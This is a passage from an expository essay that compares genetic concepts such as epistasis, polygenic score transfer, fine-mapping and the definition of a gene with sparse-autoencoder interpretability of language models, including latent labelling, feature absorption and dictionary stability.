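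Better records would explain some of this variation, but perhaps not all. Kingdom and Wright note that mice with the same genes and surroundings can still differ, even in whether disabling a gene kills them.

### Genes that depend on each other

In epistasis, the effect of one variant depends on which other variants are present. Suppose researchers disable gene A, gene B, both or neither, and measure the harm f in each case. The interaction is:

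interaction = f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

If the interaction is zero, disabling A does the same harm whether or not B works. In Beadle's fruit flies, the interaction is not zero. The vermilion and cinnabar mutations block successive steps in making the same brown pigment, so either one alone removes all of it. If f is the share of pigment lost, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The second mutation does no further harm because the first has already stopped production.

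Redundant parts give the opposite result. Suppose that removing either of two parts costs 0.1, and removing both costs 2.0:

interaction = 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.8

Anyone who tests the parts separately will conclude that they contribute 0.2 between them, a tenth of the true figure.

Costanzo and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had tested for such interactions by making more than 23 million yeast strains, each with mutations in two genes. About 550,000 pairs of mutations did more harm than expected from the single mutations, and about 350,000 did less. Together these make up roughly 4% of the pairs, but a typical gene interacts with many others.

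A cell can also respond to the loss of a gene by making more of something else, which geneticists call genetic compensation. Rossi and colleagues showed this in zebrafish in 2015. When they temporarily blocked the product of a gene called *egfl7*, the fish developed severe blood vessel defects. Fish with a mutation that permanently disabled the gene were mostly healthy and made more of a related group of proteins. A knockout with little effect therefore doesn't prove that the gene normally does little.

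With so many interactions, it may seem surprising that polygenic scores, which only add up separate effects, predict anything well. Hill, Goddard and Visscher explained why in 2008. Suppose a trait appears only in people who carry both version A and version B, and a share p of the population carries each, independently. Carrying A makes no difference without B, but on average it raises the chance of the trait by p, and an additive model can use that average. The share of the variance it captures is:

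additive share = 2p / (1 + p)

The additive model captures 95% of the variance if the frequency p is 0.9, 67% if p is 0.5, and 18% if p is 0.1. In the last case only one person in 100 has the trait, so the trait varies little. Across three such pairs of genes, one at each frequency, the model captures 78% of the total variance, even though the genes in every pair interact completely.

The same example shows why good prediction does not guarantee a stable effect. The average effect of A is 0.9 where 90% of people carry B, but 0.5 where half do. Even an accurate additive model's estimate for A therefore depends on how common B is in the population used to fit it.

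Averages can also hide effects that reverse. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict traits from 64 variants in simulated individuals. In the simulation, each variant x is either 1 or −1 and can interact with one partner, so its effect is:

effect of variant i = βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ

If βᵢ is 0.3 and βᵢⱼ is 0.5, the effect is 0.8 in individuals whose partner variant is 1 and −0.2 in those whose partner variant is −1. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 0.3, which doesn't match the effect in any individual. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, used a trained network to calculate each variant's effect in each individual, then recovered both β's from how the effect varied. The data were simulated, but researchers can study latents in the same way, by measuring a latent's effect on one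 input at a time.

### Scores that lose accuracy

Yengo and colleagues' height score was two to four times less accurate outside populations of European ancestry. Martin and colleagues found a similar loss in 2019 for 17 traits. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that accuracy in their study was 2.5-fold lower in East Asian populations and 4.9-fold lower in African ones, while *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* gives the African figure as 4.5-fold.

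A score can lose accuracy in a new population even if the variants have the same effects there. Scores often rely on a SNP that is only correlated with the causal variant. If the correlation is 0.9 in the population where researchers built the score, the SNP captures 0.9², or 81%, of the variance the causal variant contributes. If the correlation is 0.4 in another population, the SNP captures only 16%. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) estimates that differences in these correlations and in how common the variants are explain 70–80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index.

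The accuracy of polygenic scores also varies among people of similar ancestry. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, tested scores on white British people. According to *Populations, Traits, and Their Spatial Structure in Humans*, a score for blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men, and one for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest group as in the oldest. A score for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the poorest group as in the richest. Differences in ancestry are unlikely to explain these gaps. The variants may have different effects in these groups, or other influences on the trait may vary more in some groups than in others.

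Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, measured genetic distance on a continuous scale instead of comparing groups. They found that a score becomes less accurate as a person's genetic distance from the original sample increases, even among people whom researchers would assign to the same ancestry group. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports the same trend for scores that predict whether someone takes up smoking. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for a score built from people of European ancestry, but only −0.33 for one built from people of African ancestry.

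### What activates a coffee latent

Context can affect both whether a latent activates and what it does once it is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined both. They set out to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each layer. Over 150 of the latents had labels that mentioned coffee. Three of these responded very differently to the surrounding words:

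| Label | When the latent activates |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | On "coffee", with or without other words around it |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | On "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | After "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |

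Nobody could have predicted these differences from the labels. But the third latent is consistent, since "something a person drinks" would describe its behaviour in all these cases. The automatic labeller probably wrote "wine and coffee" because those are common drinks in the text it was given. If so, this is the same kind of mistake as crediting a SNP with its neighbour's effect. In ordinary text "coffee" often follows "cup of", and only an unusual phrase such as "cup of poison" separates the two.

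Three other latents, in different layers, were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different parts of the same passage. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee latents within layer 18, using ten terms chosen to suit each label. The latent with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five sets. They tested only a few hand-picked examples, so the results show that such labelling failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

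A standard SAE reads the activation for one token at a time, but by the middle of a network that activation also reflects earlier words. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured part of this mixing in six small language models. They took words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and split the average activation for each use into a part that belongs to the word, a part that belongs to the class (noun or verb), and a remainder specific to the combination. Geneticists would call this remainder an interaction. It was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth, reaching 2–8% of the total variation in a token's activation. As in genetics, the additive effects were larger, and the word alone accounted for 19–38%. Most of the rest was specific to the sentence.

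Earlier words can also leave traces that a latent's activations do not show. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a latent activates, the network's later activations still point partly in that latent's direction. The trace lasts longer in continuous documents than in sentences shuffled together from different documents, so it reflects the wider subject as well as the sentence.

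Labellers who look only at a latent's strongest activations will tend to overestimate how often its activations match its label, just as a clinic that sees mostly ill carriers of a variant will tend to overestimate how often carriers become ill. Looking at a random sample of all the latent's activations corrects this bias.

### What a latent does from one prompt to the next

Steering sometimes has much the same effect whatever the prompt. Ronge and colleagues found a latent for regret and sadness that turned even "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a melancholy story. But a latent's effect can depend on the strength of the steering as well as the context. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote about baseball. Weak steering with a tennis latent changed this to soccer and basketball, and only stronger steering produced tennis, followed by a list of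 other sports.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation for thousands of latents in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active, ablated it on each, and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. Each set of changes is a vector with one entry per token. If a latent always has the same kind of effect, its vectors all point in the same direction.

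Hoang and colleagues found that the effects of latents rarely had a single consistent direction. They first examined latents that help the model match cities with countries. Of the 10,632 that were active often enough to judge, across three types of SAE, only 25 had effects with a consistent direction. The effects of about 19% varied within a few dimensions, and those of more than half fitted none of the patterns the method can recognise. The researchers also examined latents involved in copying words or applying rules given in the prompt. Only 3 of 239 had effects with a consistent direction, counting each latent once for every task it was selected for.

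For the second group, the arrows may exaggerate the instability. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it lowers the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The two arrows are almost at right angles, even though the latent does the same job both times. In one task, ablating nine such latents cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, whereas ablating nine similarly active latents chosen at random left it at 94% on average. If researchers recorded the score of the correct answer instead of the scores of particular words, the effect might look stable. Kendler's last criterion applies here too, because the stability of an effect depends on choosing the right description of it.

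A mismatch between what activates a latent and what it does is harder to dismiss. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. He selected 14 latents that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Based on what activates them, all 14 could be labelled "maturity". He then multiplied their activations by five in immature cells. The three latents from the last layer moved the network's output towards that of a mature cell every time. But nine of the other 11 moved it away from maturity more often than towards it, and for ten of the 14 the direction varied from cell to cell. All of these shifts were tiny, so their direction matters more here than their size.

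### Removing several parts at once

Researchers can also underestimate a part's importance when they remove it, because other parts of the network may compensate. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes a sentence with the right person's name. They identified the attention heads that copy the name, but when they ablated those heads, other heads took over much of the copying. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar self-repair in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models that had never had parts disabled at random during training, and so had not been trained to cope with damage.

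Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Language models typically rescale an activation to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 in directions at right angles, so that the activation has a length of 5. After rescaling to a length of 1, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers remove the first component, the second contribution grows by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1.0, although the second component's output before rescaling is still 4. In the zebrafish, by contrast, the cells changed what they made. Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that rescaling can restore up to 30% of the direct effect of an ablated head, and that self-repair as a whole is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt.

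To detect backups, researchers have to remove parts together. In layer 5 of Geneformer, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 latents one at a time and found 1,393,850 sizeable effects on latents in three later layers, with a median of 284 per latent. Even a search this thorough would make a latent with a good backup look unimportant. He therefore also ablated eight groups of three latents, most of them from the same biological pathway, and calculated:

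ratio = |effect of all three| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

The average ratio was about 0.74 for pairs of latents and 0.59 for groups of three. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but latents that served as backups for one another would give a ratio above 1. In the earlier example of two redundant parts, the ratio is 2.0 / 0.2 = 10. For the two fruit fly mutations, it is 1 / 2 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 therefore suggests that the latents act in sequence or duplicate one another's effects. Each group of three had one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so removing an early one may already have weakened the later ones.

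The ratio can also fall below 1 without any interaction, because it ignores the direction of each effect. If A raises a later latent by 1 and B lowers it by 1, the joint effect is 0 and so is the ratio. If the separate effects were independent, followed a bell curve around zero and added up, the ratio would be about 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for groups of three, which is close to what Kendiukhov found. There is some evidence of real interaction, though. All three effects should have the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time, and the ratio would then be 1 if they added up, but Kendiukhov classified only 5.8% of cases as additive. The signed interaction defined earlier would give a clearer answer, because it separates cancellation from dependence.

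Testing every pair in a dictionary of a million latents would take about 500 billion ablations, but few latents are active on any one prompt. If 50 are active, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a computer can test them all without the breeding that yeast experiments require.

### New text and new versions of a model

A dictionary also depends on its training text. Kissane and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the direction that makes a small chat model refuse harmful requests. An SAE trained on general web text could not rebuild that direction from a few interpretable latents, but one trained on conversations could. GWAS have a similar bias because they also find what is common in their sample, and 95.2% of participants by early 2023 were European, according to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*.

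Companies also keep training their models after someone has made a dictionary. The same group found that an SAE trained on a base model usually reconstructs the activations of its chat version well, though it failed for one of the models they tested. The dictionary needs good reconstruction to transfer, but good reconstruction doesn't show that the labels still apply. Fine-tuning could leave the coffee direction in place while changing what activates it or what later layers do with it. Researchers would need to repeat the labelling test and the ablations on the new model.

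### Changing one thing at a time

The ways a gene's effect varies all have close counterparts in networks, except dependence on an unknown background. The surrounding text acts as an environment, other latents can change a latent's effect as other genes can change a gene's, and labels can fail on new kinds of text as scores fail in new populations. But a network given the same input computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, and researchers can record all of them, so if a latent has an effect on one prompt and none on another, the cause is somewhere in the recorded activations.

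The context that changes a latent's effect may still be missing from the dictionary. The fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison captured 85% of the variance in the activations, leaving 15% that its latents did not describe. Two prompts could activate the same latents equally and differ only in this remainder. A researcher can test whether the remainder matters by copying it from one prompt into the other and repeating the ablation, but nobody can run an equivalent test on the Dutch siblings.

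She can also vary the context, but she can't try every prompt that people will write. Ding and colleagues' approach suggests a partial remedy, although no published work appears to have applied it to labels. She could measure how far various texts are from those used for labelling, then plot the label's accuracy against that distance. If accuracy falls steadily, she can use the curve to estimate roughly where the label will stop being useful.

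## Whether genes and features are natural units

Researchers who measure how a latent's effect changes with context have to assume that the latent is part of the network rather than a product of the dictionary they trained. This assumption, the first premise of the strong claim, holds better for genes than for latents, but even geneticists no longer agree on where one gene ends and the next begins.

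### How the gene lost its edges

*The Ever-Evolving Concept of the Gene* quotes Johannsen's description of genes as present in "unique, separate and thereby independent ways". Molecular biologists after Johannsen found that DNA does not divide so neatly. Most human genes consist of coding segments separated by stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. In alternative splicing, cells join different selections of these segments, as they do with the NCAM gene. Genes can also overlap, so that the same letters belong to two of them. The DNA that controls a gene can also lie far from it. For example, the switch for the gene *SHH* in the developing hand is about a million letters away, inside another gene. A change in the switch can give a person extra fingers, but whether the switch is part of *SHH* depends on how "gene" is defined.

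Geneticists have tried to write a better definition of a gene. According to *Beyond the Gene*, 25 researchers spent two days debating one in 2006 and settled on "a locatable region of genomic sequence, corresponding to a unit of inheritance", with links to regulatory and other regions. *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* describes a later proposal that a gene is a union of sequences that need not be adjacent. The working definition preferred in *Open questions* counts all the spliced versions from one place as a single gene, but it relies on the word "functional", which the paper describes as hard to pin down. Even with this definition, researchers could not agree on how many protein-coding genes people have.

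*Beyond the Gene* reports a growing view that the gene concept has begun to outlive its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that scientific concepts often change as research proceeds, and that biologists doing cutting-edge research still describe their results in terms of genes. They can do so because most uses of the word don't depend on exactly what counts as part of a gene. A doctor testing for Huntington's disease, for example, counts the CAG repeats at one known place in the DNA, and the count is the same whatever else is considered part of the gene. The disputes are about how to group stretches of a DNA sequence that every laboratory reads the same way.

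### Neighbours that travel together

A study can still pick out the wrong stretch of DNA, because variants that people inherit together are correlated across a population. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium, and it makes GWAS affordable. *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* explains that a few hundred thousand well-chosen SNPs can stand in for much of the common variation in the genome. But the SNP with the strongest association is usually only a neighbour of the causal variant.

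Suppose variant C affects height and its neighbour M does nothing. Geneticists measure the correlation between them with r², the share of the variation in one that the other predicts. The strength of a GWAS signal is roughly the sample size multiplied by the share of the trait's variance that the variant accounts for. If r² is 0.9, M appears to account for 0.9 times as much variance as C. With a signal of 40 at C:

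signal at M = r² × signal at C = 0.9 × 40 = 36

Both signals pass the usual GWAS threshold, which corresponds to about 30. But these are expected values, and random error in both will make M look stronger than C in about one study in six. Doubling the sample reduces this to about one in 13. If r² is 1, though, everyone who carries one variant carries the other, and no sample from that population can separate them.

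Fine-mapping is the attempt to find the causal variant within such a region. Early studies concentrated on the variant with the smallest p-value, according to *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*. Newer methods give every variant a probability of being the cause. If exactly one variant is responsible and all were equally plausible beforehand, each variant's probability is roughly proportional to e raised to half its signal. C is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as M to be the cause, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%.

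Geneticists usually report a 95% credible set, which *Genome-wide analysis implicates inner ear development in Ménière disease* defines as the smallest set of variants whose probabilities add up to 0.95. In this example, C's probability is below 0.95, so the set contains both variants. Laboratory experiments may then show which one affects the trait. Sometimes the method produces no credible set, as happened for seven regions in *Clustering of lymphoid neoplasms by cell of origin*, a study of blood cancers. A credible set expresses uncertainty about which variant is the cause, but the variants in it exist whichever method a geneticist uses.

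### Splitting and absorption

The list of latents depends on the method. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into three latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This isn't necessarily a problem, since a researcher can use either the broad latent or the narrow ones.

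Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described a less obvious kind of change, in which a specific latent absorbs a more general one. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction w, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + w. One dictionary has a latent for each direction and rebuilds "short" with both active. Another keeps the latent for s but replaces the latent for w with one along s + w. It can rebuild "short" with that latent alone, so the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

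| Word | Active latents, separate features | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |

Both dictionaries represent the letter S and the word "short" perfectly. If 100 of every 1,000 words that start with S are "short", the first dictionary needs 1,100 activations of these two latents and the second needs 1,000. The sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss adds up the strengths of the activations instead of counting them, but it is also lower for the second dictionary. For each "short", the first dictionary has two activations of 1, which add up to 2, while the second has one activation of √2, or about 1.41, because s + w has that length and every dictionary direction has a length of one.

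Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned to turn off the general latent whenever the specific one was active. In Gemma 2 2B, they then found a latent that tracked words starting with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active. Ablating the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, and this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S".

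They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption probably also explains why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent missed "al-". A label such as "starts with S" may therefore describe something the network represents, while the sparsity penalty determines which words the latent leaves out.

### Parts that come apart again

The same penalty can make an SAE combine independent features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no separate latents for blue and square.

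Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions because they carried information it had missed. For example, one GPT-2 dictionary had a latent for "make sure" with no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Other latents made the reconstructions worse until the researchers removed similar latents from the smaller dictionary, which showed that the added and removed latents represented the same information.

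To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four parts. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent may therefore be partly a combination of these parts and partly something that the network represents separately.

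Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied two fairly small models and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Training the same dictionary again

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ if their training starts from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers between SAEs. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. This allows an angle of up to 45 degrees, but matches that close don't happen by chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the smaller of their main examples,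 a latent's best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,072. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had accurate labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. An accurate label therefore doesn't indicate that a second run would find the same latent. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many latents recur across runs, along with how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

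Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to see which latents recur. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. On average, a latent recurred in about three quarters of the runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

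Removing a group of stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were rarer and often responded to punctuation or word fragments. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents almost disappeared. Checking whether latents recur can therefore expose a failure that automatic label scores miss.

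The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 80 of which pointed in unrelated directions while 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane differently.

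This suggests that researchers could report the plane as a counterpart to the credible set, leaving open which direction within it matters. However, credible sets rest on the assumption that one of their members is the cause. The artificial plane contained 20 real features, but a plane in a real network may contain no special directions.

### Concepts that curve

Days of the week may be such a case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days form a ring, with consecutive days next to each other. Activations for colours, ages and temperatures also lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what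 the model does.

A dictionary can reconstruct a ring in several ways. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reach any point on it, with at most two active at once. Rotating all four by 20 degrees works just as well. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, also work, and only one needs to be active at a time. Nothing about the ring makes one of these dictionaries the correct one, so two training runs could produce different dictionaries without either being wrong.

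Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix these approaches. Some latents respond to a small stretch of a curve, others to much of it, and several may cover the same part. They propose looking for groups of latents that tend to activate together or exclude one another, and treating each group as the unit. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Curvature could explain much of the disagreement between runs, but they have not measured how much it explains.

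### When a dictionary is unique

A dictionary need not be arbitrary if the data meet certain conditions. Mathematicians studied these conditions before anyone used SAEs on language models. A small example shows what can go wrong. Take four directions in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6)

The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first latent plus 1.4 times the second. It also equals the third plus the fourth. Each description uses two latents and they share none, so two researchers with the same dictionary could disagree about which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even if every training run produces an identical dictionary.

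In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), Nelson and colleagues give a condition under which a dictionary can describe an activation in only one way. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. The description is unique if the spark is more than twice the number of active latents. In the plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3, and descriptions with one active latent are unique but those with two may not be. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so they check a looser condition on the combinations of latents that actually occur.

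Learning the dictionary itself also requires variety in the data. Nelson and colleagues assume that no two features always occur together, because an SAE could not tell such features apart. Geneticists face the same problem when two variants have an r² of 1. They can look for a population in which the variants occur separately, and network researchers can write text in which one concept appears without the other.

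*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be recovered even if they outnumber the dimensions and their number isn't known in advance. But as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes, much of this mathematics assumes that the data came from a particular kind of process. The mathematics shows that an SAE could find a network's features if the network has features of the right kind, but whether it does is in dispute.

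Researchers can also make dictionaries more stable directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and kept the latents that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so one latent can replace two opposite ones, and made other small changes that improved both stability and reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026) increases agreement between runs by tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction.

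Agreement between runs is only informative if the runs could have disagreed. Archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be mixtures of typical activations, had seemed unusually stable. But every run in the original experiments had begun with the same dictionary, so the runs were not independent. When Brzozowski and Chung used different starting points in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries fell only to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones.

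### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that real units may exist despite this disagreement. They assume that a network builds each activation from a few features on a fixed list, and that these features occur in enough different combinations. From this, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A shorter dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents for some inputs.

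They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, that person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". A combined word saves effort only while the parts appear together, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better for people who also see them apart.

Real dictionaries are probably too short to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable number of active latents, a short dictionary should still recover the most common features, and a longer one should recover more of them. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the thousandth most common feature is a millionth as common as the first. The number of features the theorem guarantees then grows with the square root of the dictionary's length. A dictionary four times as long has twice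 as many guaranteed features, but they make up half as large a share of its latents. This smaller share would reconcile the theorem with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method whose components must be at right angles, the shared proportion was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

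The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. The latent for texts beginning with the letter "a" got worse as dictionaries grew and then improved again. But the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, so an overly strict limit on active latents may have caused the splitting.

This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, in which absorption occurred even though the SAE had enough latents for every feature. The difference is that both features in that example always had a strength of 1. If "starts with S" has a strength of 1 and "short" has a strength of 2, using the combined direction s + w at a strength of 2 supplies the right amount of w but too much s. The "starts with S" latent cannot subtract the excess because it cannot go below zero. Absorption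 avoids this error only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. That is plausible for a single word, and the absorbing latents they found mostly responded to single words.

The evidence for atomic features is encouraging, but the tests were not very demanding. The theory predicts that "many" latents will match, so a match rate of 40% would also have fit the prediction. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, not the internal activations of a chatbot.

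### More than one useful description

Williams and colleagues think the search for a single correct set of parts is misguided. Biologists explain an organism through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition of a network in the same way, by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network's behaviour.

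This is a good reason to accept dictionaries of different sizes. Someone studying a model's knowledge of chemistry may want a latent for each element, while someone sorting documents may need only one for chemistry. It is a weaker defence of dictionaries that differ because of their random seeds. Cells and organs are different levels of description, and biologists can explain how one makes up the other. Two runs of the same SAE are meant to describe the same level. If they disagree, a researcher should be able to translate one description into the other, as with two sets of axes for the same ring; otherwise, at least one may be wrong.

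Several descriptions can be acceptable without all being equally good. Geneticists can define a gene with or without the distant DNA that regulates it, but any description that put the Huntington's mutation on a different chromosome would be wrong.

### What inheritance showed

Geneticists had evidence of separate units of inheritance decades before they knew what genes were made of. For example, green seeds reappeared among Mendel's peas after skipping a generation, which showed that the parents' contributions had not blended.

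Morgan's work on fruit flies supplied a stricter test. His group measured the distance between two linked genes by how often their traits became separated in offspring. Suppose genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring, and B and C in 10%. If the genes lie on a line, A and C should separate in about 15% if B is between them, or about 5% if A is between B and C. A result of 30% would not fit. The fruit fly's genes fell into four linked sets, which Morgan's group identified with the chromosomes that biologists could see under a microscope. Later, Hermann Muller changed genes with X-rays, which suggested that they were physical objects. Some biologists still disagreed, including Richard Goldschmidt, who pointed out that a gene's effect can depend on its position and suggested that the chromosome acts as a whole.

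Mendel's and Morgan's experiments could have counted against treating genes as separate units. Traits could have blended in Mendel's peas, and Morgan's distances between genes could have failed to fit on a line. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, always produces a list of separate latents, even if the network's weights are random or it represents a concept as a ring. Separate latents are therefore not evidence that the network's own units are separate.

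Recurrence is better evidence because independently trained dictionaries can disagree. The difference between trained and random versions of GPT-2 strengthens this evidence by suggesting that the recurring latents reflect something the network learned. But every run used the same kind of SAE with the same preference for sparsity, so the runs could share a bias. Morgan's maps were more convincing because the microscope observations did not depend on the same assumptions as the crosses.

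A comparable check on features would have to avoid SAEs. A researcher could use the weights of later neurons to find which directions they respond to. If many of them respond to the days of the week along the same few axes, those axes are good candidates for units, but if their directions are spread evenly around the ring, the ring itself is a better candidate. She could also compare saved copies of a network from different stages of training. A feature that appears or disappears while its neighbours stay the same would behave somewhat like a gene that mutates alone. The obvious latents to test first are those that recur in nearly every run, which were about half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment.

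## What gene maps and feature maps proved useful for

Geneticists put genes to use before settling what a gene is. Doctors use genetic findings to diagnose rare diseases and estimate the risk of common ones, and drug companies use them to choose which proteins to target. Each use depends on only some of the five premises.

### Diagnosis and prediction

Diagnosis comes closest to what the search for single genes promised. In 2023 the Deciphering Developmental Disorders study reported on 13,449 patients in Britain and Ireland, most of them children, with severe developmental conditions that doctors could not explain. The study found a genetic cause for about 41%. Among diagnosed patients whose parents had also given DNA, about three quarters had a mutation that neither parent carried.

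Incomplete penetrance matters less for diagnosis than for prediction, because the doctor starts with someone who is already ill. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain mutation develop a condition that affects 0.1% of everyone else. Of 100,000 carriers, about 30,000 will be ill, and only about 100 of them would have been ill without the mutation. A doctor who finds the mutation in a child with the condition can therefore be more than 99% sure that it is the cause, whereas a healthy newborn with the same mutation has only a 30% chance of becoming ill.

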